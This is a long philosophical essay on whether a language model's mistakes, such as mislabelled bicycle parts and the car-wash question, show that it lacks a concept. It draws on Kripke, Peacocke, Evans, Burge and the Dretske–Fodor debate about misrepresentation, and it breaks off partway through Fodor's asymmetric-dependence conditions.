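# Whether an AI system's errors can show that it lacks a concept

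## When a mistake seems to show a missing concept

An argument from failure concludes from a system's mistakes with a concept that the system lacks that concept. People argue this way about pupils, small children and animals, and now about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers of mind care about the argument because to assess it they have to say what thinking about something requires. People who test AI systems care because they have to interpret bad scores. The argument is hard to judge because people, who certainly have concepts, make mistakes with them all the time.

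In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a tutor whose student does well on arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has grasped arithmetic, then learns that the student scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The student may have cheated, or memorised answers to questions the tutor kept reusing. Either way, the tutor now doubts that the student understands arithmetic at all.

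In the AI case, ChatGPT's image generator drew a bicycle and labelled its parts. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, checked the labels. The rear brake was labelled with the name of a frame tube, the big gear at the back was labelled "rear brake", and a label for a spoke pointed at blank space. Marcus concluded that the system "doesn't actually understand how the various parts function".

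### Concepts, representations and how a model gets them

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind of thing, a property or an individual as such. Someone with the concept of a horse can think about horses as horses. A weighbridge also responds to a horse, but it would respond in the same way to gravel of the same weight.

A representation is an internal state or a sign that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being. For example, when a fuel gauge's needle points to F, its content is that the tank is full. If the needle sticks on F while the tank runs dry, the gauge misrepresents the tank, because it still has that definite content and the content is now false. A pebble on the dashboard cannot misrepresent the fuel level, because it is not about fuel.

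A system can misrepresent something only if its states have content, and it is hard to explain where content comes from. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of a frog with a neural state that flies cause and that bees sometimes cause too. If the state were about whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong about a bee. A theory of content has to explain why the state is only about flies. Misrepresentation would therefore be evidence that a system has content, but part of the dispute about machines is whether a given wrong answer is a misrepresentation or only looks like one to us.

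A language model gets any representations it has from training. The model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. An algorithm keeps adjusting the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, on example requests with good responses and on responses that people have ranked. Nobody ever programs in a rule for what counts as a brake. Researchers have to find out afterwards what the network can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, so they can score many models in the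 same way.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from failure runs as follows.

1. The system makes mistakes on these cases, which call for the concept C.
2. Anything that had C would not make these mistakes.
3. So the system does not have C.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Anyone can check premise 1 by reading the answers, provided the grading is fair. Premise 2 is a much broader claim. It covers every possible holder of the concept, human or machine, so no number of wrong answers can establish it. In its most extreme form, it becomes the perfect-use criterion, under which whoever has a concept must always apply it correctly.

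Marcus's post shows how quickly premise 2 can shift. He also asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, found many faults in the picture, and then granted that the average human could not have done the task either. But the average human has the concept of a brake. Marcus replies that anybody knowledgeable about bikes would spot the problems immediately. That is probably true, but then the argument can show only that the system lacks a mechanic's knowledge, which is much less than lacking the concept.

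A question that spread across social media in February 2026 illustrates the same difficulty. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that four chat assistants all said to walk, and that one theme of the online discussion was that language models cannot infer prerequisites that humans take for granted. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models and 10,000 people. Only five of the models answered correctly across repeated trials, and 71.5 per cent of the people said to drive. We would not infer that the other 28.5 per cent do not know what a car wash is. They probably answered in a hurry and focused on the short distance.

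Grzankowski and colleagues state a weaker version of the argument, on which failure only lowers one's confidence that the model has the capacity in question. How far it should fall depends on a ratio:

odds of C after the mistake = odds of C before × P(mistake | has C) / P(mistake | lacks C)

Suppose that all 10,000 people had the concept of a car wash, so that people with the concept make the mistake with probability 0.285. Suppose also that someone without it would always say walk, because of the distance. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 0.285. If a stranger says walk, and we started with odds of 99 to 1 that the stranger has the concept, the odds drop to about 28 to 1, which is still a probability of 97 per cent. If a machine says walk and we started with even odds, the probability drops from 50 to 22 per cent. (This assumes that a machine with the concept would make the mistake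 as often as people do, which is a large assumption.) After the same wrong answer, we would still be confident that the stranger has the concept but would doubt that the machine does, entirely because of what we believed beforehand.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that failure suggests a missing capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system having that capacity. For example, models have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but this may be because they receive the word as three tokens rather than as individual letters. Some philosophers go further and call it a fallacy to infer a missing capacity from failure.

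### Four things "it lacks the concept" can mean

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is unclear, because people use the same words for four different claims, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

People who say that a system lacks a concept sometimes mean that **nothing inside the system represents the thing**. A reader commenting under *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, noted that the model had labelled an empty spot as a hand, and took this to show that it had no internal representation of body parts. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reported that labelling errors were still occurring in August 2026. But a misplaced label is weak evidence about what is inside the model, because the fault could lie in whatever step puts words onto the picture. A probe gives more direct evidence. It is a small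 classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it works. A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. A probe that fails is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that a small classifier cannot read.

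Another claim is that **something inside represents a different thing**. For example, a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is" may have a state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. It may instead have one that tracks the number of the nearest noun, which would yield the right verb in most sentences but the wrong one here. If the state tracks the nearest noun, errors should be concentrated in sentences where the subject and nearest noun differ in number, and be rare elsewhere. If it tracks the subject but is sometimes wrong, errors should be more scattered. Even a clean pattern doesn't establish what the state represents without a theory of content because, as the frog example illustrates, someone can always redescribe the errors as correct representations of something else.

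A more hopeful claim is that **the concept is there but the system does not use it on this task**. The evidence for this is that the same system succeeds when the task changes but the concept stays the same. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "drive" to the car-wash question in all 100 trials when given a short prompt that structured its reasoning on its own, and mentioned every time that the car must be at the car wash. When the same prompt was placed inside two longer ones, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and in none of 20 with the other. The network was the same throughout, so it is hard to say that it contained nothing about what a car wash requires.

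Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that each hide an impossibility among numbers that invite calculation, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases. Models often pointed out the problem and then complied anyway, and the researchers retested four models on these cases. All four answered correctly over 90 per cent of the time when the researchers named the trap, or when they asked about the bare fact without the task. A gentle hint was as effective for only two of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to apply it. That is a fair reading of the retested cases, but the model had already mentioned the problem in those, so its knowledge was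 never much in doubt. The researchers did not retest the cases in which a model complied without objecting, which made up roughly 29 to 60 per cent of responses depending on the model. In those cases, the model may lack the knowledge.

The most sweeping claim is that the system has no contentful states at all. Millière and Buckner trace one version to Bender and Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone never encounters the things words stand for and so cannot learn what words mean. Mistakes are no evidence for this view, because it implies that correct answers lack content too. The relevant evidence is about how the system came to be, including whether human-written text connects a model's states to the world closely enough and whether training can give those states the function of representing anything. Anyone who holds the view also cannot say that the model misrepresents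 brakes or car washes, since a state without content cannot be wrong about anything and its errors need no psychological explanation.

### Correct answers are ambiguous too

A correct answer also proves little about whether a model has a concept. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. When asked whether to walk or drive to get a car washed, a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is its safe default for questions of this type. Changing the errand separates the two explanations. Someone who is only buying a gift card at the car wash should walk, but a model with a fixed default will still answer "drive".

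Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios this way. In one version of each pair an unstated constraint applies, and in the other a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes it. p<sub>A</sub> is how often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is gone. The difference, S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>, is 1 for a model that always chooses the action when the constraint applies and never when it doesn't, and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint, including one that chooses the action every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p<sub>A</sub> of 1.00, which would be a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, but a p<sub>R</sub> of 0.18, so its S was about 0.82. Human raters reached 0.87, though this figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same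 ratings to select the scenarios.

A separate experiment on seven models varied the distance to the car wash. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at the short distance in every phrasing. But its preference still changed with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. It gave the right answer mainly because it tended not to recommend walking, whatever the destination.

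This also weakens the case that models have the knowledge but don't use it. Every request in Wu and colleagues' set contains an impossibility, so the set can't distinguish a prompt that helps a model use its knowledge from one that makes it treat every request as suspect. When Li and colleagues tested prompting fixes on their pairs, only one of twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable gain in S, and that gain was small.

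Success can also mislead on a larger scale. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns against inferring broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring human-like processes from human-level answers, since different mechanisms can give the same output.

Right and wrong answers therefore need the same careful handling. The first step is to say what having the concept requires, because premise 2 has no definite meaning until then. The next is to ask what the system's internal states represent. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each offer a theory on which a state can be about something and still often be wrong about it. The third step is to check whether the test itself produced the failure. The remaining failures should then be sorted by kind, and *An Essay concerning machine understanding*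 (2024) locates the evidence more in the patterns of errors than in the fact that models err. Looking inside the model comes last because researchers need to know what to probe for, and the pattern of errors suggests this.

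## Setting the standard for having a concept

Suppose a small child calls a cow a "horse" and also believes that horses lay eggs. Whether either mistake shows that the child lacks the concept of a horse depends on what having the concept requires. If it requires telling horses from other animals, the first mistake matters more, and if it requires knowing basic facts about horses, the second does. The standard has to be set before the judge sees the answers, because a judge who sets it afterwards can pick whichever one gives the verdict they wanted.

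According to Jerry Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004), most English-speaking philosophers of the twentieth century held that having a concept is a matter of sorting and inferring. On this view, someone with the concept of a tree can tell trees from other things and draw some of the inferences that follow from something's being a tree, for example that a woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. Fodor rejects this view. In his summary of it, having the concept of a partridge involves "generally getting it right" about partridges. It is difficult to say how generally someone must get it right, and which cases matter most.

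### Getting every case right

Under the strictest standard, the perfect-use criterion, a single misapplication shows that someone lacks the concept. Nobody would meet this standard, because everyone has at some point mistaken a stranger for a friend or a distant cow for a horse.

The perfect-use criterion also implies that nobody has ever mistaken a cow for a horse. To believe that a distant cow is a horse, a person needs the concept of a horse, but according to the criterion, anyone who makes this mistake lacks that concept. I doubt that any philosopher would defend the criterion, but people rely on something like it whenever they offer one absurd answer from a chatbot as proof that the chatbot lacks a concept.

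A weaker form of the criterion requires correct use only under good conditions. An error in bad light no longer counts, but an error in good light, by a sober person with plenty of time, still shows that the person lacks the concept. This is closer to how we judge people, but it requires a list of good conditions, and an argument by Saul Kripke suggests that we can't write that list without first assuming which concept the thinker has.

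### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, the right answer was 5. All her past answers fit both functions, and collecting more doesn't help, because the sceptic can move the threshold up. Saying that she learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, doesn't help either. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that matches ordinary counting for small heaps but not for large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic even allows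 her perfect access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. The challenge is to find one that makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke himself calls the quus hypothesis wild, but similar hypotheses about a language model are much less so. A network trained mostly on short sums might well have learned a procedure that works for those and fails on longer ones, and a benchmark of short sums would not reveal the failure.

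The obvious reply is that she means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum, even for numbers she has never added. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Her answers with such a brain would not show how she is disposed to answer now, just as being able to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it would not give her the potential to be world champion.

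For judging mistakes, a more serious problem is that people can be disposed to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who never carries when he adds. For 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means plus and has got it wrong. But another function gives exactly his answers: add each column separately and throw away whatever should be carried. If what Smith means depends on how he is disposed to answer, he means this other function, and 28 is correct. (The "fly or bee" problem about the frog, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, has the same structure.)

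Two people could agree on every answer Smith will ever give and still disagree about whether he lacks the concept of addition or has it and keeps making the same mistake. Counting his errors therefore won't settle their disagreement.

### Why "good conditions" threatens to be circular

Jared Warren tries to solve the problem by specifying which conditions count. On his account, someone means plus if, in the great majority of normal situations, they are stably disposed to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air is interfering with the person's general thinking. The disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as the questions go on. None of these conditions mentions meaning, so the account does not seem circular.

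The encyclopedia objects that someone who meant a function like quus could also give the sum under these conditions, and that answer would be wrong for the function they meant. There are infinitely many such functions. It's hard to see how a description of sobriety and rest could exclude them all without including the condition that the person means plus, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

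The circularity is clear in Smith's case. He is sober and rested, but he still fails to carry the 1. If we say that conditions can't be good for him because people add correctly under good conditions, we have already assumed that he is trying to add. If we judge the conditions only by whether he is sober and rested, he fails the standard and lacks the concept of addition, even though one reminder might be enough to correct him.

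David Lewis thought the sceptic was ignoring how unnatural quus is. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them is doing something different, so addition is the better candidate for what someone means. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies both to functions and to the properties that appear in laws of nature. Even if Lewis is right, I don't think his answer helps with Smith, since adding without carrying is also a simple function.

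A tester can still fix the good conditions before the test and justify them by something other than the answers. For example, a particular wording of the instructions might be known to help on unrelated tasks. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, but it stops the tester from explaining away every failure afterwards. Millikan, who regards concepts as fallible abilities, uses history to pick out the conditions that matter. The tester can also watch how Smith reacts when someone points out the missing 1. If he says he forgot it, he probably means plus. The sceptic can redescribe that reaction too, but a judge choosing between two plausible explanations can use it as evidence.

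### Inferences that a thinker must find compelling

Another approach is to say that some mistakes matter far more than others. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argues that each concept has a possession condition, which says what a thinker must do to have it. Often the condition is that the thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", meaning that they strike the thinker as right without any further argument. Fodor, in a review of the book, the London Review of Books' *Unpacking a dog*, quotes the example of conjunction, the concept that we express with "and". The relevant inferences are:

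- from P, together with Q, to "P and Q"
- from "P and Q" to P
- from "P and Q" to Q

The thinker must also find them compelling because they have these forms. For a concept like red, the condition might be partly about the judgements the thinker makes when looking at things.

On this standard, someone with the concept of conjunction may believe any number of false conjunctions and may lose track in a long proof. It is a more serious failure to accept "the shop is shut and the bus is late" but see no reason to accept that the bus is late, and if distraction or confusion doesn't explain it, one such failure can matter more than a hundred factual errors.

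Meeting the standard proves less about whether a system has a concept than failing it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, grant for the sake of argument that a language model follows the rules for "and". They point out that an AND-gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same structure, and its inputs could be any two-state conditions in an electrical panel. The structure amounts to conjunction only if the parts it joins are already true or false. So Peacocke's condition can help us judge a language model only if we have independent reason to think the model's states have content.

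Fodor's own objection is that nobody can say which inferences belong in the condition. If all of them do, then everything someone believes about trees helps to fix their concept of a tree, and since any two people disagree about something, no two people share the concept. If only some do, we need a principle for selecting them. "It's a tree, so it's a plant" looks like a better candidate than "it's an adult tree, so it's over an inch tall", though both are reliable. Fodor thinks the only principle available is a distinction between truths that hold because of meaning and all other truths, and that no one has explained what that distinction is.

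In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argues against even the best candidates, such as the claim that whoever grasps the thought that every vixen is a female fox must assent to it. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls this a strict link between understanding and assent because it allows no exceptions. Williamson argues that the link has exceptions even for "every vixen is a vixen". He imagines Peter, who thinks "every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he rejects "every vixen is a vixen". He is wrong about logic and about foxes, but he uses "every" and "vixen" normally in other conversations, and we can argue with him about vixens.

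In a real case, the logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens sometimes fails. Modus ponens is the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q, and it's hard to think of a better candidate for defining "if". Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, whom McGee counts as a second Republican, a distant third. McGee thought it was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But he thought it wasn't reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because in that case Carter probably would have. Most logicians try to explain the example without giving up modus ponens, but none of them thinks that McGee doesn't understand the word "if".

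Someone who likes Peacocke's approach can require only that a person with the concept be disposed to accept the inference, even if fatigue, confusion or a deviant theory sometimes stops them from accepting it. This is sensible, but we then need a list of permissible obstacles, which may be as hard to write as the list of good conditions.

I think Williamson's cases excuse fewer errors than they first seem to. Peter and McGee have reasons for what they reject, and their normal use of the words elsewhere makes up for one deviation. A system that accepted "every vixen is a female fox" in one wording and rejected it in the next, with no theory behind the change, would have neither excuse. A system might also state the definition correctly but misapply it, which is a different failure.

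### Being able to think the thought

Fodor concludes that having a concept requires no particular knowledge or skill. To have the concept of a dog is just to be able to think about dogs as dogs. On this view, someone who was thinking about dogs could be wrong about them in any way and still have the concept. Errors can only be evidence about whether the person is thinking about dogs. The drawback is that Fodor's standard gives a judge very little to test.

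Gareth Evans offers a more testable standard in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the garden is wet can also think that the garden is hot. Someone who has these concepts must be able to form that thought, even if they don't believe it and are hopeless at judging temperature.

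Suppose a system reasons well about red apples and heavy suitcases but can't reason about a heavy apple. It doesn't infer that the apple will weigh down a bag or be hard to lift. This would suggest that the system treats "heavy suitcase" as a single unit, with no separate part that stands for heaviness and could occur in other thoughts. Its correct answers about suitcases would then be weak evidence that it has the concept of being heavy.

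How serious a failure is depends on how much recombination we demand. Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weak way of meeting the constraint from a stronger one. An animal that has seen green fruit and blue bugs meets the weak version if it can represent a blue fruit only when one is in front of it. To meet the stronger version, it must be able to form the thought when the fruit is absent. It also matters whether the animal can use the thought. If it represents the fruit as blue but fails to act, when a short inference from what it already knows would be enough to work out what to do, that casts doubt on how general its thinking is.

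Some failures to recombine concepts are only weak evidence that a system lacks them. A sentence may be too long to keep in mind, and most people can't make sense of "the number seven is asleep" because it's unclear what would make it true. A fair test would combine familiar objects and properties in short, sensible sentences that the system is unlikely to have seen before.

Philosophers also disagree about whether recombination is required at all. Nicholas Shea, replying to critics in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, says that the representations we use in deliberation might turn out not to be freely recombinable. We would then revise our theory of concepts, having been wrong about one of their properties, rather than conclude that people have no concepts. He still sees a deep difference in this respect between people and current chatbots. *Distinctively Human*, a commentary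 on his work, takes a stricter view. It says that language models don't meet the standard for genuinely having concepts, because they process only linguistic form and lack the experience that human concepts connect with. This objection concerns what a model's states connect to, so no amount of successful recombination in text would answer it.

### Burge's patient

All these standards concern what one thinker can do alone. Tyler Burge argued in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) that this leaves out other people. His example is a man with many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it stiffens the joints. The man also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints.

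When the doctor tells him this, he gives up his belief and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts, asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He doesn't reply that he was using the word in his own way. He took himself to be talking about the condition that doctors call arthritis, and his belief about that condition was wrong.

Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and personal history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. MIT course notes on the paper quote Burge's stipulation that the two situations differ only in these ways and in whatever necessarily goes with them. Burge interprets the second situation as one in which the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody there has taught him a word for it. When he says that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he says something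 true about a different condition. So which concept a person has depends partly on how the people around them use words.

One could object that the patient's belief was true because he had a private concept that covered thighs, much as one could say that Smith was right about 28. The patient's reaction to the doctor counts against this objection, because someone with a private concept would have had no reason to back down.

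On Burge's standard, a person can contradict the definition of a word and still have the concept, provided that they defer to those who know better. A cyclist who calls a frame tube the rear brake can still have the concept of a brake. But deference has limits. Burge's example is someone who thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. When this person says they have been drinking orangutans for breakfast, we don't conclude that they have a false belief about apes.

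Hilary Putnam's example of elms and beeches shows how common this kind of reliance is. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses it to introduce his work to AI researchers. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and know nothing that distinguishes the two. But if such a person points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. If having the concept of a beech required being able to tell beeches from elms, these people would lack it.

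### Does a language model defer?

Language models learn from text written by people who know what arthritis and beeches are. If relying on those people in this way is the kind of deference Burge describes, a model could make serious errors about arthritis and still have the concept.

Mandelkern and Linzen tentatively answer yes to a narrower question, whether a model's words refer to things. They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, saying that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Now suppose a model trained on the same sentence repeats it. People often object that the model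 has encountered only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have a history of use, which can fix what they refer to whether or not the model has access to that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language entirely through a screen. Most people would say that his words refer, although he is almost as isolated from the world as a model. But Izzy plausibly intends to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some such intention, as long as it can be as light and unreflective as a child's, and they leave open whether models can have it.

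Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't borrow a name's reference from the people who use it. They cite Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he has not borrowed the name's reference. To borrow it, he must intend to use the name for the same man as the people he heard it from. The intention can be implicit, but the speaker needs a concept acquired from other people's use of the name, and that concept has to explain why the speaker says it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a model plays this role, because training only adjusts the model to predict tokens, and the same kind of network could be processing amino acids instead of words. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment, so its internal states can't determine which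 one it means.

The point about "bat" is weaker than the rest. The token starts with the same vector in every sentence, but later layers adjust it based on the surrounding words, so the network's states can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This doesn't affect the argument about intention, which rests on a claim about what prediction training can produce. I don't think either side has shown what it can produce.

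Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about words, the model may still lack the concepts. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* contains words that refer to pesticides, but the photocopier has no concept of a pesticide. Burge's patient differs from the photocopier partly in what he does when the doctor corrects him. A chatbot will often accept a correction too, but it may also give way when the user is wrong. The patient presumably wouldn't have changed his mind about arthritis because a stranger on a bus told him to. A model that accepted good corrections, applied them to related questions and resisted bad ones would look much more like the patient. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that it intended anything.

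The table shows when each of four errors would establish that a thinker lacks a concept.

| Standard | A slip | A false theory | Failure to recombine | Failure on the plainest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use | Yes | Yes, once it leads to a misapplication | Yes, if it leads to a misapplication | Yes |
| Correct use under good conditions | No, if conditions were bad | Yes, if it leads to a misapplication under good conditions | Yes, if it leads to a misapplication under good conditions | Yes, if conditions were good |
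| Peacocke's possession conditions | No | Only if the thinker no longer finds a defining inference compelling | Only if it removes a defining inference or judgement | Yes, if judging these cases correctly is part of the condition |
| Fodor's ability to think about the thing as such | No | No | No, but it is evidence | No, but it is evidence |
| Evans's generality constraint | No | No | Yes, unless memory or a nonsensical combination explains it | No, if the thinker can still form the thoughts |
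| Burge's deference to a community | No | No, if the thinker accepts expert correction | Burge's case does not settle this | Yes, if the thinker is as far off as the orangutan drinker |

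## Dretske on how a state can be wrong

People do mistake cows for horses, so a theory of content has to allow for error. The simplest causal theory doesn't, because it says that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory. On this theory, the frog's state means "fly or bee", so the frog is never wrong about a bee.

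Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argues that error is hard to explain in terms of causation because only something that actually exists or happens can cause a state. If the cause of a state is also what makes it true, the state will be true every time it occurs.

Dretske spent much of the 1980s looking for a theory that bases content on reliable links with the world but leaves room for mistakes. He revised it in 1986 and again in 1988, and the revisions affect which errors count against a system.

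### Information cannot be false

Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information a channel carries. Dretske wanted to know what information a particular signal carries. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he gives this definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

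P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of fuel is 1. The second condition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived. The link must also be lawful. If two people's phones always rang at the same time by coincidence, neither phone would carry information about the other. In his later work Dretske calls this relation indication. For the simplest states he leaves out k, because knowledge already has content and the theory is supposed to explain content.

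Dretske has reasons for requiring a probability of 1, though the requirement seems extreme. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a horse and 0.91 probable that it is brown, but leave the probability that it is a brown horse below 0.9. It would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies, even if each copy met the threshold for carrying information about the one before it. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking does not know that the ball is red. Dretske thinks that any threshold below 1 would allow cases like this, in which someone has the information that something is so but does not know it.

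No real gauge is perfectly reliable, since its spring could snap or a prankster could interfere with it. Dretske replies that we work out the probabilities while holding certain background facts fixed, which he calls channel conditions. Similarly, we call a fridge empty even though it is full of air molecules. He admits that our choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

On this definition, a signal can't carry the information that a horse is present unless one is. Dretske says false information isn't a kind of information, just as a decoy duck isn't a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

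### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a state in an animal's brain occurs 100 times. Horses trigger it 95 times and cows at night trigger it 5 times. If we treat these proportions as the probabilities, then

P(horse | state) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(horse or cow at night | state) = 100/100 = 1

The animal often has neither a horse nor a cow nearby, so the second probability, which is calculated without the state, is below 1. The state therefore meets both of Dretske's conditions for carrying the information "horse or cow at night", but it doesn't carry the information "horse". If its content is the information it carries, all five apparent errors are correct uses of the concept "horse or cow at night".

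This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor's paper made famous. It arises even when errors are rare, since one cow in a million occurrences of the state would bring the probability of a horse below 1. A state always correlates at least as well with "horse or cow" as with "horse", so anyone who assigns content by the best correlation will choose the longer list and count fewer occurrences as errors.

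Treating darkness as a breakdown in the channel conditions doesn't settle what the state represents at night. Only horses trigger the state in daylight, so in daylight it carries the information "horse". But it could equally well mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" after dark. Fodor makes this objection to every theory that fixes content by what causes a state in normal conditions. Such a theory also has to explain why the state keeps the same content when conditions are not normal.

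### Dretske's learning period

In the 1981 book, Dretske argues that learning fixes a state's content and that errors come later. He compares this to a map, where blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water. It still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Dretske thinks learning does something similar for brain states, although nobody assigns their meanings. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with feedback, until the child has an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

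If the animal in the example met the cows only after it had finished learning, the probability of a horse given the state was 1 during learning. The state would then mean "horse", and the five responses to cows would be errors.

The same approach rules out some other unwanted contents. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water receives information about oxygen too. Dretske points out that we can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. A child who doesn't call them water has learned to respond to water and not to oxygen.

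Fodor calls the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He objects that there is no clear moment when a child stops learning a word and starts simply using it, and that innate states have no learning period. His main objection is that a cow at night would also have triggered the state during learning, if one had appeared. Dretske can't dismiss this case as hypothetical, because on his theory the information a state carries depends on what would trigger it as well as on what did. So learning linked the state to "horse or cow at night", and the state is not in error when a cow at night triggers it later.

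Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. Fodor thinks this gives up the theory, because the content now depends on what the teacher intends to reward, and an intention already has content. Fodor is right about teachers, but correction doesn't always need one. An animal that approaches the wrong thing may find nothing to eat without anyone intending it.

In *Covariance II* (1989) and the chapter after it, Robert Cummins adds that people and animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If a learning period must produce a perfect indicator, there may never have been a learning period.

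### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, doesn't rely on a learning period. He starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. A cow at night triggers the animal's state only because it looks like a horse and horses trigger the state. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too. But if the animal learned to tell cows from horses, cows would stop triggering the state and horses would still trigger it. Fodor calls this dependence asymmetric because it runs in only one direction.

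The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the conditions. A state means "horse" if

1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. if anything else causes it, that link depends on the link with horses, and the link with horses does not depend on it in return;
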